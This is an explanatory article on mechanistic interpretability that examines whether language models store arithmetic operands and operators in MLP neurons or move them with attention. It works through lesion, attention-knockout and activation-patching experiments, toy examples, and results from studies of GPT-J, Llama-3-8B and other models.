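# Stored in Neurons or Moved by Attention: Locating Operator and Operand Computation in Language Models

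## Operators, operands and the parts of a transformer

Given the text "7 + 5 =", a language model will usually continue with "12". To do this, it has to combine two operands, the values 7 and 5 that the computation acts on, with an operator, the plus sign, which determines what is done to them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained neural networks, use small sums as a test case because the answers are easy to check and an experimenter can change an operand or the operator while leaving the rest alone.

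One way to find where a model keeps something is to ask what would have to be deleted to remove it. Suppose a model is given an addition problem whose first number is 7. If it lost the 7, it would answer as if the first number were blank. If it lost the plus sign, both numbers would still affect the answer, but nothing would lead the model to add them. If it lost the ability to add, it could not add any numbers. Each of these may depend on its own set of neurons. Alternatively, the 7 may be a temporary pattern of activity that general machinery carries from one place to another, in which case there may be nothing in particular to remove.

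### The machine

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words, numbers or symbols from a fixed vocabulary. Leaving spaces aside, "7 + 5 =" comes to four tokens. Each token has a position in the text, and the model keeps a separate vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers, for every position. At the start this vector reflects little more than the token itself. It then passes through a stack of layers (28 of them in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters), and each layer adds something to it. Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, write the update at any one position as

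h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

where h(l) is the vector after layer l, a(l) is the output of the layer's attention block and m(l) is the output of its feed-forward block, or MLP (short for multilayer perceptron). The running total h is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and whatever a layer writes into it stays there unless a later layer takes it out again.

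The two added terms depend on different inputs. The MLP's output at a position depends only on the vector at that position. The MLP consists of thousands of hidden units, called neurons. Each neuron computes a single number from the vector, scales its own fixed output vector by that number, and adds the result to the stream. Attention uses the vectors at the current position and all earlier ones. An attention block consists of several heads working in parallel. Each head computes a weight for each of these positions, applies a linear transform to the vectors there, and adds the weighted sum of the results to the current position. Attention is the only part of the network that passes anything between positions, as Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) point out in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*.

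After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. In "7 + 5 =", the equals sign is at the final position, also called the answer position because the model predicts the answer from the vector there.

This design imposes two constraints. First, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the vector at the 7 cannot contain information about the plus sign or the 5, and the 5 is the earliest position where information about all three can be combined. Second, the vector at the answer position starts out as the vector for an equals sign, which is the same for every problem. Without attention, the model would make the same prediction after "7 + 5 =" as after "90 − 31 =". Attention must therefore move some information that depends on the 7 to the answer position. The open questions are what form that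 information takes when it is moved, and what neurons do to it before and after.

### Three accounts

On the stored account, identifiable neurons acting at some position hold the contribution of an operand or an operator, so deleting them should remove that contribution and little else. The idea goes back to *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), which treats each neuron as a memory entry. The neuron's input weights are a key that matches some pattern in the text, and its output vector is the value retrieved. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) gives a recent version for arithmetic. It summarises earlier work in which deleting a set of "arithmetic neurons", mostly in middle and later layers, severely impaired arithmetic but left many other abilities comparatively unharmed.

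Individually, however, these neurons respond to patterns in the inputs or the result, such as a value within a certain range, a remainder on division, a digit pattern, or two equal operands. Nikankin and colleagues, who described them, call the collection a "bag of heuristics". The neurons therefore do not obviously store a 7 or a plus sign, and losing some of them would hurt addition without removing any particular number from the model.

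The routing account places the contribution in activations, the numbers that the network computes afresh for each prompt, which attention moves to wherever the model uses them. The same heads could carry a 7 in one prompt and a 9 in another, so deleting neurons may remove nothing specific to either. This account rests on the work of Elhage and colleagues, who described moving information as the fundamental action of attention heads. They studied toy models with at most two layers and no MLPs, and they named the missing MLPs as a major weakness of the work. Their analysis shows what heads can do, but it doesn't establish how a full-sized model adds.

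A third view, the route-then-compute account, draws on both of the others. Attention gathers the operands and the operator at the answer position, and neurons there combine them into a result. Stolfo and colleagues interpret their experiments on GPT-J and three other models this way. *All for One* (Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar view of Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, in which the last token needs access to the other tokens in only a couple of middle layers and does the rest of the computation alone. *Assign and Add* (2026) shows the division more plainly in a small model built for study, where probes (simple classifiers used to read a quantity from the activations) could predict the model's output just after the final MLP but not just before it. If this account is right, the opening questions have different answers, because there could be neurons to delete for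 addition but none for the 7.

### What "where" can mean

Some of the disagreement between these accounts comes from conflating three locations: where the model represents an input, such as the 7 in "7 + 5", where it selects the operation, and where it first produces the result, 12. Selecting the operation involves more than having a plus sign in the text, because "7 + 5" and "the sum of 7 and 5" contain different tokens but call for the same procedure. A neuron that matters for producing the result may have no role in representing the inputs.

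To distinguish components that carry operands from those that carry results, Stolfo and colleagues swapped activations between two questions with different operands. In some pairs the answers also differed, and in others they matched, as with 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. Swapping a component's activations should have an effect in both cases if it carries operands, but only when the answers differ if it carries the result. In GPT-J, the attention blocks at the last token fit the operand pattern, and the MLPs around layer 20 fit the result pattern.

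In *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) studied the same division in GPT-NeoX-20B, an older open model with 44 layers. After every attention and MLP block, they converted the residual stream at the last position into a prediction, as if the network ended there. On additions with larger numbers, the first operand was the top prediction after some attention block in 49% of the questions and the second in 45%, at around layer 21 on average. Neither was ever the top prediction after an MLP block. The plus sign appeared after attention at layer 37 in almost every question. The correct sum began to emerge around layers 35 to 40 and became the top prediction only at the end.

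Decoding a vector into words shows when content starts to resemble a word, but the model can use that content many layers earlier. In 64% of cases, only one of the two operands ever appeared as a top prediction. The model needs both to get the answer right, so the other was presumably present in a form that the method cannot translate into a token. The evidence is clearer for the operator. When Baeumel and colleagues replaced the attention output at the last position with the output from a subtraction prompt, the change at layer 14 already cut the probability of the correct answer by more than 30%, 23 layers before the plus sign became decodable.

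### Lesions, knockouts and patches

For that reason, most of the evidence comes from experiments that change something inside the model and measure the effect on its answer. There are three main kinds.

A lesion, or ablation, replaces the output of a neuron, a head or a whole layer with something uninformative. The simplest replacement is zero. Other options are the component's average output over many prompts, or its output on one other prompt, which researchers call resampling. Each removes different information. Suppose a neuron at the answer position is active on all additions, and slightly more active when the first operand is 7. Setting it to zero removes information about both the operation and the operand. Replacing it with its average over many additions keeps the operation but removes the 7. Using its value from "3 + 5 =" replaces the information about the 7 with information about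 the 3. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly more principled than zero because zero has no special meaning as an activation. Mamidanna and colleagues refine the average by taking it only over prompts that have the same token at the position in question, so the position of the 7 keeps its 7 but loses whatever it had picked up from the rest of that particular prompt.

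Two experiments described as "removing" a neuron may also differ in scope. Setting the neuron to zero at every position amounts to deleting its output weights from the model, while setting it to zero only at the answer position is a much narrower change.

Attention knockout blocks one position from reading another in chosen layers. Geva and colleagues, who introduced the method, set the attention score to minus infinity before the softmax, the step that turns scores into weights summing to one. The blocked position then gets zero weight, and the remaining weights grow to keep the sum at one. Blocking the equals sign from reading the 7 leaves the 7 in place at its own position, along with every neuron and head. The equals sign may still get information about the 7 indirectly, by reading the position of the 5, which may have read the 7 earlier. Geva and colleagues stress that the method tests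 where critical information propagates, not where it is located. They blocked nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J.

Some attention links matter for reasons unrelated to content. Models tend to put a lot of attention on the first token of the text, which is often just a start marker. The marker carries no operand, but performance collapsed when Mamidanna and colleagues cut the link to it, so they left that link open in all their experiments.

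In activation patching, the experimenter runs the model on "7 + 5 =" and saves its internal activations, then runs it on "3 + 5 =", overwrites one chosen activation with the saved one, and checks whether the answer moves from 8 towards 12. Repeating this across layers and positions maps where the difference between the two prompts has an effect. Tracing the operator therefore requires prompts that differ in the operator, such as "7 + 5 =" and "7 − 5 =". Components that treat the two prompts alike, for instance because they respond only to the fact that a number comes next, will not show up on the map. A resampling lesion is the same operation under another name. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) treats zeros, averages and resampled values all as sources for a patch.

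### Necessary and sufficient

A patch can go in either direction. Putting an activation from a corrupted prompt into a clean run tests whether the original activation was necessary for the right answer, while putting a clean activation into a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore that answer. Heimersheim and Nanda emphasise that neither result implies the other.

A component can be necessary for a model's answer without being sufficient for it. Suppose the clean prompt is "7 + 5 =" and the corrupted prompt is "9 − 5 =". In the clean run, changing the 7 to a 9 gives 14 and changing the plus to a minus gives 2, so the 7 and the plus are both necessary for 12. In the corrupted run, restoring only the 7 gives 2 and restoring only the plus gives 14. Neither is sufficient, so an experimenter who tested one component at a time for sufficiency would miss both. Tests for necessity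 can miss redundant components. If two heads each bring a copy of the 7 to the answer position, removing either one alone changes nothing, and an experimenter who removed one head at a time would see no sign that either matters.

Sufficiency tests can also mislead, because a component late in the network receives everything that earlier components computed. Copying the last MLP's output at the answer position from "7 + 5 =" into a run on "3 + 5 =" may well change the answer to 12, even if that output contains only the finished result and no trace of the 7 or the plus sign.

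A claim that part of a model is sufficient or necessary holds only for the prompts tested. Mamidanna and colleagues describe their pared-down version of Llama-3-8B as sufficient and necessary for high performance. Of the problems that the full model gets right, the pared-down version correctly answers 99.5% of those of the form A + B + C, but only 31% of those of the form A − B + C.

### Why "tissue" is a figure of speech

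The word "lesion" comes from neurology, as does the temptation to speak of neuron tissue, meaning a set of neurons whose removal would abolish one specific computation. Early neurologists placed speech production in the inferior frontal lobe because patients with damage there had lost the ability to speak normally. In *The return of the lesion for localization and therapy*, Joutsa, Lipsman and colleagues (2023) still count causal inference as the great advantage of lesion studies over brain imaging. If damage to a structure impairs a function, that damage is sufficient to cause the impairment, but other damage could cause it too. Amnesia, for example, can result from lesions outside the hippocampus, the region most associated with memory, and the lesions that cause it map onto a connected network better than onto any single region. Neurologists, too, have therefore had to distinguish damage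 to a region from damage to its connections.

The comparison with the brain fails in one important respect, because a transformer applies the same neurons, with the same weights, at every position in the text. No part of the network is dedicated to the first number in a sum the way a patch of cortex is dedicated to part of the visual field.

Attention heads also have weights that can be deleted. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (Roll, Kries and colleagues, 2026) zeroed between a quarter and all of the weights in single attention or feed-forward matrices of five models with about a billion parameters each. It then scored the resulting text for symptoms used in the clinical study of aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. At least one symptom appeared in 59.4% of responses after feed-forward damage and in 56.8% after attention damage. The mix of symptoms differed,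 but overall the two kinds of damage were about equally harmful.

The stored account therefore relies on neurons specific to some content, whereas the routing account relies on transport that would serve any content. Both kinds of part can be deleted, but if deleting a head that carries operands stops the 7 from arriving, it should stop a 9 too. The distinction is not perfectly clean. Geva and colleagues found that when a model completes "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple", attention heads typically extract the answer, and these heads often encode links between particular subjects and their attributes in their own weights. Neurons can also be less specific than the stored account implies. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated features, so deleting one that responds to a 7 may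 also damage something unrelated to numbers.

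## Why a value moved by attention leaves no neurons to remove

The stored and routing accounts predict different results from lesions because neurons and attention heads add different kinds of vectors to the residual stream.

### What a neuron adds and what a head adds

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* gives the output of an MLP at one position as

MLP(x) = Σᵢ g(kᵢ · x) vᵢ + b

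Here x is the vector at that position, kᵢ and vᵢ are the key and the output vector of neuron i, and b is a constant. The dot product kᵢ · x measures how well x matches the key, and g is a non-linear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

Deleting neuron i removes the term g(kᵢ · x) vᵢ. The size of this term varies with the prompt, but it always points along vᵢ, a fixed trained weight. If vᵢ raises the probability of "12", or marks the first operand as a 7, the deletion removes that content from every prompt that would have activated the neuron. The constant b remains, but it can't encode whether the operand is a 7 or a 9 because it is the same for both.

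Content rarely depends on one neuron. The key-value paper studied a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons in each layer, and a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top prediction differed from that of every neuron in it. A lesion would therefore usually have to remove a set of neurons to remove one specific thing.

Not every neuron stores what it writes. Suppose a neuron's activation were 7 when the input number is 7 and 9 when it is 9, so that it wrote 7vᵢ or 9vᵢ. It would be passing on the number it received, and deleting it would affect all numbers. For a value to count as stored, it must be in the weights.

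For an attention head, Elhage and colleagues derive an equation that amounts to

head(t) = Σₛ aₜₛ W_O W_V xₛ

where t is the position that receives the information, s runs over the positions it can attend to, and aₜₛ is the attention weight from t to s. W_V and W_O are trained matrices whose product is the head's linear transform. Two other matrices, W_Q and W_K, determine the attention weights.

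In this equation, the 7 appears only in xₛ, the vector at the 7's position, which comes from the prompt. If the prompt has a 9 instead, xₛ changes while W_O and W_V stay the same. Deleting the head removes W_O W_V x₇ for the 7 and W_O W_V x₉ for the 9. The central difference from deleting a neuron is that the removed vector points in a different direction for each value.

In principle, an edit to W_V could block the 7 and let the 9 through if the two had independent directions in the residual stream. But a head usually works in a small subspace, often of 64 dimensions. Baeumel and colleagues note that GPT-NeoX-20B has a separate token for each integer from 0 to 520. A 64-dimensional head cannot represent all 521 integers in independent directions, so removing one would tend to disturb others.

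### A sum with no neurons

A small invented example shows how far attention can get by itself. Let one coordinate of each vector hold the number at that position: 7 at the first operand, 5 at the second and 0 everywhere else. A single head at the equals sign puts a weight of 0.5 on each operand, and W_O W_V doubles the coordinate. The head then adds

2 × (0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 5) = 12

to the vector at the equals sign.

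The model still has to turn this coordinate, z, into a token. It can give each candidate number c the score zc − c²/2, which is highest when c equals z. When z is 12, the score is 72 for "12" and 71.5 for both "11" and "13". For each candidate, the score is a multiple of z plus a constant, so a linear output layer with bias terms can compute it, again without neurons.

Such a model might have thousands of neurons for other purposes, and deleting all of them would leave the answer at 12. The same weights give 14 for "9 + 5 =", and deleting the head leaves z at 0 for every problem, so deleting neurons or heads cannot produce a model that can add a 9 but not a 7.

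Attention knockout does have a specific effect here, but the effect depends on how it is done. Masking the link to the 5 before the softmax moves all the weight to the 7, so the head adds 2 × 1 × 7 = 14, as if a second 7 had replaced the 5. Setting the weight on the 5 to zero after the softmax leaves the weight on the 7 at 0.5, so the head adds 2 × 0.5 × 7 = 7, as one would expect if the 5 were blank.

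How much this matters depends on where the rest of the attention goes. Suppose the head puts weight a on each operand and the rest on a start marker whose coordinate is 0, and W_O W_V multiplies by 1/a, so that the sum is still 12. Masking the link to the 5 now gives 7/(1 − a). That is 14 when a is 0.5, but only about 7.8 when a is 0.1, because most of the freed weight goes to the marker. Masking the marker distorts the sum far more. When a is 0.1, it raises each operand's weight from 0.1 to 0.5, and the head adds 60 instead of 12. This may partly explain why performance collapsed when Mamidanna and colleagues cut the link to the first token.

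### A table with one neuron per sum

A lookup table made of neurons can produce the same sum. Suppose attention brings the operands to the equals sign in a different form, with one coordinate for each possible value of each operand, set to 1 if the operand has that value and 0 otherwise. One neuron adds the coordinates for a first operand of 7 and a second operand of 5, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU. Its activation is 1 for "7 + 5 =" and 0 for "7 + 4 =" or "8 + 5 =", and its output vector raises the probability of "12".

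Deleting this neuron impairs only the model's answer to 7 + 5. It doesn't affect 5 + 7, which has its own neuron. Deleting a neuron that responded whenever the first operand was 7 would impair every sum beginning with 7, and deleting one that responded to all additions would impair them all.

A full table with one neuron for each pair of operands would need 100 neurons for single digits and 10,201 for the numbers from 0 to 100. The vectors in GPT-J have 4,096 dimensions, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives four neurons per dimension as typical, which would make about 16,000 neurons in a layer. The larger table would fill more than half of a layer for addition alone. Neurons that respond to ranges or remainders, like those in the "bag of heuristics", could cover the same problems with fewer neurons, but deleting one would then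 slightly affect many sums.

### Why multiplication needs more

With fixed attention weights, the head in the example can add the operands but not multiply them, because it computes a weighted sum. The vector that reaches the equals sign is one term that depends on the first operand plus another that depends on the second, so changing the second operand from 3 to 5 changes the vector by the same amount whatever the first operand is. This works for addition, where the answer rises by 2 whether the first operand is 7 or 9. In multiplication, the same change raises the answer by 14 when the first operand is 7 and by 18 when it is 9, so no linear transform can turn the two terms into the product.

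Extra heads and layers of attention don't help as long as the attention weights stay fixed, because a sum of such sums has the same form. Elhage and colleagues show more generally that in models without MLPs, once the attention pattern is frozen, the output is a linear function of the input tokens, leaving aside layer normalisation, a rescaling step that is not strictly linear. They also found that if a single head in a one-layer model makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely, it must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely, because once the head attends to "keep", what it adds depends on "keep" alone.

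Neurons can supply the missing step, since multiplication reduces to squaring:

(7 + 5)² − (7 − 5)² = 144 − 4 = 140 = 4 × 7 × 5

Real neurons don't square their inputs, but any smooth curve with a bend in it looks like a parabola if one zooms in far enough. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, use this to prove that four neurons with a smooth activation function σ can approximate the product of two numbers u and v as closely as one likes:

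uv ≈ [σ(u + v) + σ(−u − v) − σ(u − v) − σ(−u + v)] / 4σ₂

where σ₂ is the second derivative of σ at zero. The approximation is good when u and v are small, so the network shrinks its inputs and enlarges the output to match. With softplus, a smoothed version of ReLU, dividing 7 and 5 by 10 first gives 33.0, and dividing them by 100 gives 34.98.

These four neurons would multiply 9 by 3 just as well, so they perform an operation but store no operand. In the version with exact squares, deleting the unit that squares the sum changes the result for 7 × 5 to −4/4 = −1 and for 9 × 3 to −36/4 = −9. Every product is wrong unless the operands sum to zero, even though both operands arrive intact. The theorem shows that a few neurons are enough to multiply, not that language models multiply this way.

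Alternatively, the attention weights can depend on the content. Suppose the head puts a weight of 0.7 on the 5 because the first operand is 7, leaves 0.3 on a start marker whose coordinate is 0, and multiplies by 10. It then adds 10 × 0.7 × 5 = 35. If the first operand were 9, the weight would be 0.9 and the result 45. An earlier head has to bring the 7 to the equals sign so that it can affect the weight, but no neuron takes part. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes two main algorithms for modular addition, in which only the remainder after division by a fixed number counts, and treats attention's ability to multiply as crucial to one of them. When the researchers held attention constant, it could only average the two operands, so the neurons had to supply the non-linear step.

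In at least one commercial model, attention heads use content-dependent weights to check sums rather than produce them. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku whether 18 + 5 = 23. They broke down the attention scores into contributions from pairs of features, which are directions in the residual stream with a recognisable meaning. At the 23, a feature for numbers spaced five apart matched the second operand, which made one group of heads attend more strongly to the 5. Replacing the 5 with a 6 reversed the effect, and a different group of heads took over. Kamath and colleagues saw no clear sign that the model had worked out the sum beforehand. Attention did part of the arithmetic in this case, so a strict division between heads that move values and neurons that compute them is too simple.

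The argument that fixed weights can't compute the product also assumes that the coordinates hold 7 and 5 themselves. If they held logarithms, adding them would give log 7 + log 5 = log 35, and a suitable output layer could pick "35" without any neurons. This method fails for zero, which has no logarithm, and it makes addition the hard case. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, found a version of it in a small transformer trained to multiply modulo 113. Modulo 113, 7 is 3⁸ and 5 is 3⁸³, and adding the exponents gives 3⁹¹, which is 35. The model still needed neurons because it represented the exponents as angles, and adding two angles means multiplying their sines and cosines.

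### How a plus sign can take effect

The restriction on multiplication also applies to operators. Changing the plus in "7 + 5 =" to a minus lowers the answer by 10, but the same change in "7 + 3 =" lowers it by 6. If attention with fixed weights only added a "plus" or "minus" vector to the operands' vectors, both changes would be equal. The operator therefore has to alter what the model does with the second operand, which it could do in several ways.

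The most direct way to supply the operator is for an attention head to move the plus sign's vector to the answer position, where neurons receive it as one more input. The lookup-table neuron for 7 + 5 would then add the coordinates for a first operand of 7, a second operand of 5 and a plus sign, and subtract 2 before applying ReLU, so it would activate only when all three were present. Deleting it would still harm only that sum.

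A moved vector can also act as a switch for a whole set of neurons. Let p be 1 if a plus sign has arrived and 0 otherwise, and let each neuron in the addition set compute ReLU(z + 100p − 100), where z is some quantity between 0 and 100. The neuron outputs z if the plus sign has arrived and zero otherwise. A second set could do the same for subtraction. Deleting the addition set would stop the model from adding but not from subtracting, even though attention would still move the plus sign to the answer position. An experimenter who saw only this result might conclude that the deleted neurons stored the plus sign, when they actually stored the operation to perform when it arrives.

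The operator can also change where heads attend. For example, one head could add the number it attends to and another could subtract it. In an earlier layer, the second operand's position picks up the sign just before it. The adding head then attends to operands marked with a plus, the subtracting head attends to operands marked with a minus, and a head with no match attends to the start marker. With another head that brings in the first operand, the model can compute 7 + 5 or 7 − 5 without neurons. The equals sign never attends to the plus, so blocking that link would change nothing, but blocking the 5 from attending to the plus in the earlier layer would ruin the answer.

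Kamath and colleagues found a case of this outside arithmetic. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a French sentence asking for the opposite of "petit" (small) with "grand" (big). A feature for "opposite" at the answer position helped direct the attention heads that turned small into large. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the feature's effect on those heads' attention scores, the model started to predict "petit" and its synonyms.

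For arithmetic in GPT-J, Stolfo and colleagues repeated their activation swaps with the operands fixed and the operator changed. The effects appeared in the early MLPs at the operator tokens, then at the last token in the same attention blocks and MLPs that mattered for the operands. This is consistent with attention moving a vector that later neurons use. It doesn't show whether those neurons work as a switch or as a collection of separate rules, because they swapped the outputs of whole blocks rather than individual neurons.

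### What each account predicts

The table shows what the three accounts, in their pure forms, predict for "7 + 5 =". "Fails" means the answer is wrong, and "specific" means the damage is limited to one value, one sum or one operator.

| Intervention | Stored account | Routing account | Route-then-compute account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete neurons at the position of the 7 | If they hold the operand, problems with a 7 fail and others survive | No loss specific to the 7 | No loss specific to the 7 |
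| Delete neurons at the equals sign | Specific loss: one sum, one operand or one operator | Little effect | Addition fails for all operands, which still arrive |
| Remove a head that brings the first operand | Fails for any first operand | Fails for any first operand | Fails for any first operand |
| Block the equals sign from attending to the 7 | The answer stops depending on the 7 | The answer stops depending on the 7 | The same, but only in the layers where the transfer happens |
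| Patch activations from "3 + 5 =" | Patching the neurons that hold the operand moves the answer to 8 | Patching the head's output moves the answer to 8; patching neurons does little | Patching the head's output moves the answer to 8, and so does patching the later MLPs that produce the result |

The predictions for removing a head and for blocking attention hardly differ between the accounts. The reason is that anything the model holds at an earlier position must also travel to the answer position. Suppose the stored account is right and a neuron at the position of the 7 writes a vector v that marks it as the first operand. The vector at that position is then the 7's initial embedding e plus v, plus whatever else the layers have added. The equals sign can't use v where it is. A head has to move it, and what arrives is

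a W_O W_V (e + v + …)

where a is the attention weight. Blocking the link sets a to zero and removes the entire expression, including v. Deleting the neuron removes only v and leaves e, which may be enough for the model to recognise a 7. A large effect from attention knockout therefore fits the stored account as well as the routing account. It shows that something at the position of the 7 mattered, and it leaves open whether neurons had put it there.

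Neurons at the position of the 5, where all three inputs are first available, could look up 12, and attention would then have to move that result to the equals sign. The equals sign would need its link to the 5 but not a direct link to the 7. Knockouts can detect this arrangement because they show which links matter. But the same pattern would appear if heads had done the addition at the position of the 5 without neurons, as in the invented example.

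Lesions at the answer position separate the accounts better. If deleting neurons there has little effect, that supports the routing account. If it has a large effect, the next step is to check which problems the model gets wrong. Failing on 7 + 5 but not 7 + 4 suggests a stored sum, while failing on every sum that starts with 7 suggests a stored operand. Failing on all additions is harder to interpret, because the stored account allows for it if the neurons hold the operator, and the route-then-compute account predicts it. In that case, the accounts differ only in whether a procedure for adding counts as something the neurons "store".

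Researchers expect attention to move the operands before an MLP computes with them, and they already use this order to decide where to look for arithmetic neurons. *Assign and Add* found the order in a small trained model, where the MLP received almost exactly the sum of the two moved operands. In larger models, *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) swapped the outputs of single blocks between prompts such as "347 + 231 =" and "261 + 512 =", and identified particular attention blocks that brought operand information to the last token. It then searched only the MLPs after those blocks for neurons that handle individual digits, since earlier MLPs could not yet have the operands to work on. This restriction makes sense for neurons that produce the result, but the search can't find neurons that prepare the operands at their own positions.

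### Neurons that act before the move

Some neurons probably do help build a value before attention moves it. The vector that a head moves is rarely the bare embedding of a token, because early MLPs have usually added to it. To measure this for factual questions in GPT-2, Geva and colleagues decoded the vector at the last token of a subject such as "Iron Man" into its 50 most likely words and calculated the proportion related to the subject. Cancelling the output of early MLPs at that position, ten layers at a time, cut this proportion by about 88%, while cancelling attention cut it by less than 30%. Neurons had largely supplied the words that attention later drew on.

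Models seem to process numbers in a similar way. Stolfo and colleagues found that swapping the output of GPT-J's first-layer MLP at the operand tokens had a strong effect. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) deleted neurons one at a time from the first MLP of Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, and measured how much each deletion harmed the model's ability to name the next number. Many of the 16 most important neurons responded periodically as the numbers increased, most often with a period of 10. Deleting a neuron that responds to 7, 17 and 27 removes what it contributes to each of them.

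A neuron whose weights encode a fact about the number 7 stores that fact in the full sense. A model can keep the fact in its weights because it is the same in every text, whereas 7 being the first operand is true only of the current prompt. Deleting the neuron should therefore impair the model's handling of 7 wherever it occurs, including as the second operand or in a list of page numbers. If deletion impaired only sums that start with 7, that would be evidence for a stored operand in the stricter sense.

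Neurons can also affect how attention moves a value without storing any of that value. A head's attention weights depend on the vectors at the two positions it connects, and neurons help to shape those vectors. In the invented addition model, suppose a neuron at the equals sign provides the signal that makes the head attend to the operands. Without that neuron, the head might spread its attention evenly over the four tokens, with a weight of 0.25 on each. It would then output 6 for 7 + 5 and 7 for 9 + 5, half the correct answer in both cases. Removing the neuron would therefore seem to damage addition, even though the neuron does no adding itself.

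Attention heads can store an operation in their own weights. Gould and colleagues found successor heads, which turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "1" into "2", in models with between 31 million and 12 billion parameters. In these heads, W_O W_V encodes the step forward as well as passing on the value. Such a head closely resembles a set of operator neurons under the stored account, in that removing it should impair counting up from any number without affecting the numbers themselves. Some heads also store links between particular subjects and answers. When attention supplied the answer to a factual question, Geva and colleagues could find a head whose weights linked that subject to that answer in 30% of cases in GPT-2 and 39% in GPT-J. In GPT-2 these links were spread over 150 heads, and the heads that came up most often held hundreds of links each, so removing one of them to erase a single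 fact would erase many others.

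## What happens when neurons are removed

Several research groups have shown that deleting a small set of neurons can ruin a model's arithmetic. They mostly tested Llama-3-8B and its close relatives, deleting sets that ranged from a few thousand neurons down to 28. Their results are strong evidence that neurons do much of the adding. To tell whether any of those neurons store an operand such as 7 or an operator such as plus, we also need to know which problems fail, where the neurons act, and whether attention was still working.

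### The bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four open models on four-token problems such as "226 − 68 =", using only problems that the model already got right. To find the relevant layers, they replaced the output of each attention head and each MLP, one position at a time, with its output on a random other problem. Only a few heads mattered, and each copied information from one operand or operator position to the equals sign. The MLPs in the middle and later layers had a strong effect at the equals sign. In Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers, a probe could read the answer at the equals sign with high accuracy only from layer 16 onwards.

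The researchers searched for neurons at the equals sign in the last 16 layers, swapping one neuron's activation at a time and ranking the neurons by their effect on the answer. When they kept the top 200 in each layer, about 1.5% of the total, and replaced the other neurons' activations with averages, the model still favoured the right answers. The averages covered problems with all four operators, so they contained no information about which operands or operator a problem had.

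Nikankin and colleagues next plotted each neuron's activation for every pair of operands. One neuron in layer 24 was most active on subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and its output vector raised the scores of the tokens for those numbers. They call this a direct heuristic. An indirect heuristic responds to one operand, for instance whenever the first is even, and its output vector often encodes information for later layers rather than an answer. To sort neurons automatically, they compared the problems that activated a neuron most with the problems a rule should cover, and counted a match if the overlap exceeded 60%. By this measure, 91% of the 3,200 top neurons for each operator matched at least one rule.

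A few crude rules can together single out one answer. Suppose that for "226 − 68 =" one group of neurons adds a point to every number from 150 to 180, another to every number from 120 to 160, and a third to every number ending in 8. Only 158 gets three points. Removing the third group would leave the eleven numbers from 150 to 160 tied on two points each, so the answer would be about the right size but its last digit would be a guess.

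Nikankin and colleagues tested the rules by deletion. They set all the neurons for one rule to zero, then tested the model on 100 problems that the rule covered and 100 that it didn't. Accuracy fell by 29 percentage points on average, from 95%, and the covered problems suffered more. The researchers give two reasons why accuracy didn't collapse. Some neurons fail to respond to every problem that their rule covers, and the other rules still favour the right answer. (Later components may also make up for part of a lesion.)

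In a second test, the researchers took one problem and deleted neurons belonging to several of the rules that applied to it. This reduced accuracy far more than deleting the same number of neurons whose rules did not apply. In Pythia-6.9B, deleting 25 neurons with applicable rules from each layer brought accuracy close to zero at every training stage they examined.

An experimenter can therefore make the model fail on "226 − 68 =" by removing neurons chosen using only the problem's operands and result. Each of these neurons also helps with other problems. The neuron for results between 150 and 180 helps with "300 − 130 =", and the one for even first operands helps with half of all problems. The damage is specific because of the combination of neurons removed, and no part of that combination stores the number 226.

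The neurons are only partly specific to an operator. About 45% of the neurons important for each operator were unique to it, and the rest also mattered for at least one other.

### Changing one digit of the answer

A wrong answer after neurons are removed shows that they were needed, but gives little idea of what they contributed. Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons*, tried instead to produce a particular wrong answer. They first set to zero the 320 neurons in layers 16 to 31 of Llama-3-8B whose activations had the largest average effect on addition. Accuracy fell from 92.0% to 0.3%, while zeroing 320 random neurons left it at 92.1%.

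They then trained a linear classifier to predict each digit of the sum from the activations of these 320 neurons, and used its weights to rank the neurons for each digit. To change a sum's last digit from 6 to 7, they zeroed the top 50 neurons for 6 and set the top 50 for 7 to their average activation in sums ending in 7. The model would then answer "120 + 16 =" with 137. Edits like this worked in 81% of cases for the ones digit and 68% for the tens digit, but only 39% for the hundreds digit, even with twice as many neurons. Changing an 8 to a 7 in the ones place almost always worked, while changing a 9 to a 4 worked only 22% of the time.

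These neurons evidently carry the result, since the same edit changes a 6 to a 7 whatever the operands are. Some also carry information about the operands. In five cases where the method had worked poorly, Du and colleagues also shifted the neurons associated with the operands' last digits, and the success rate rose by 2 to 13 points.

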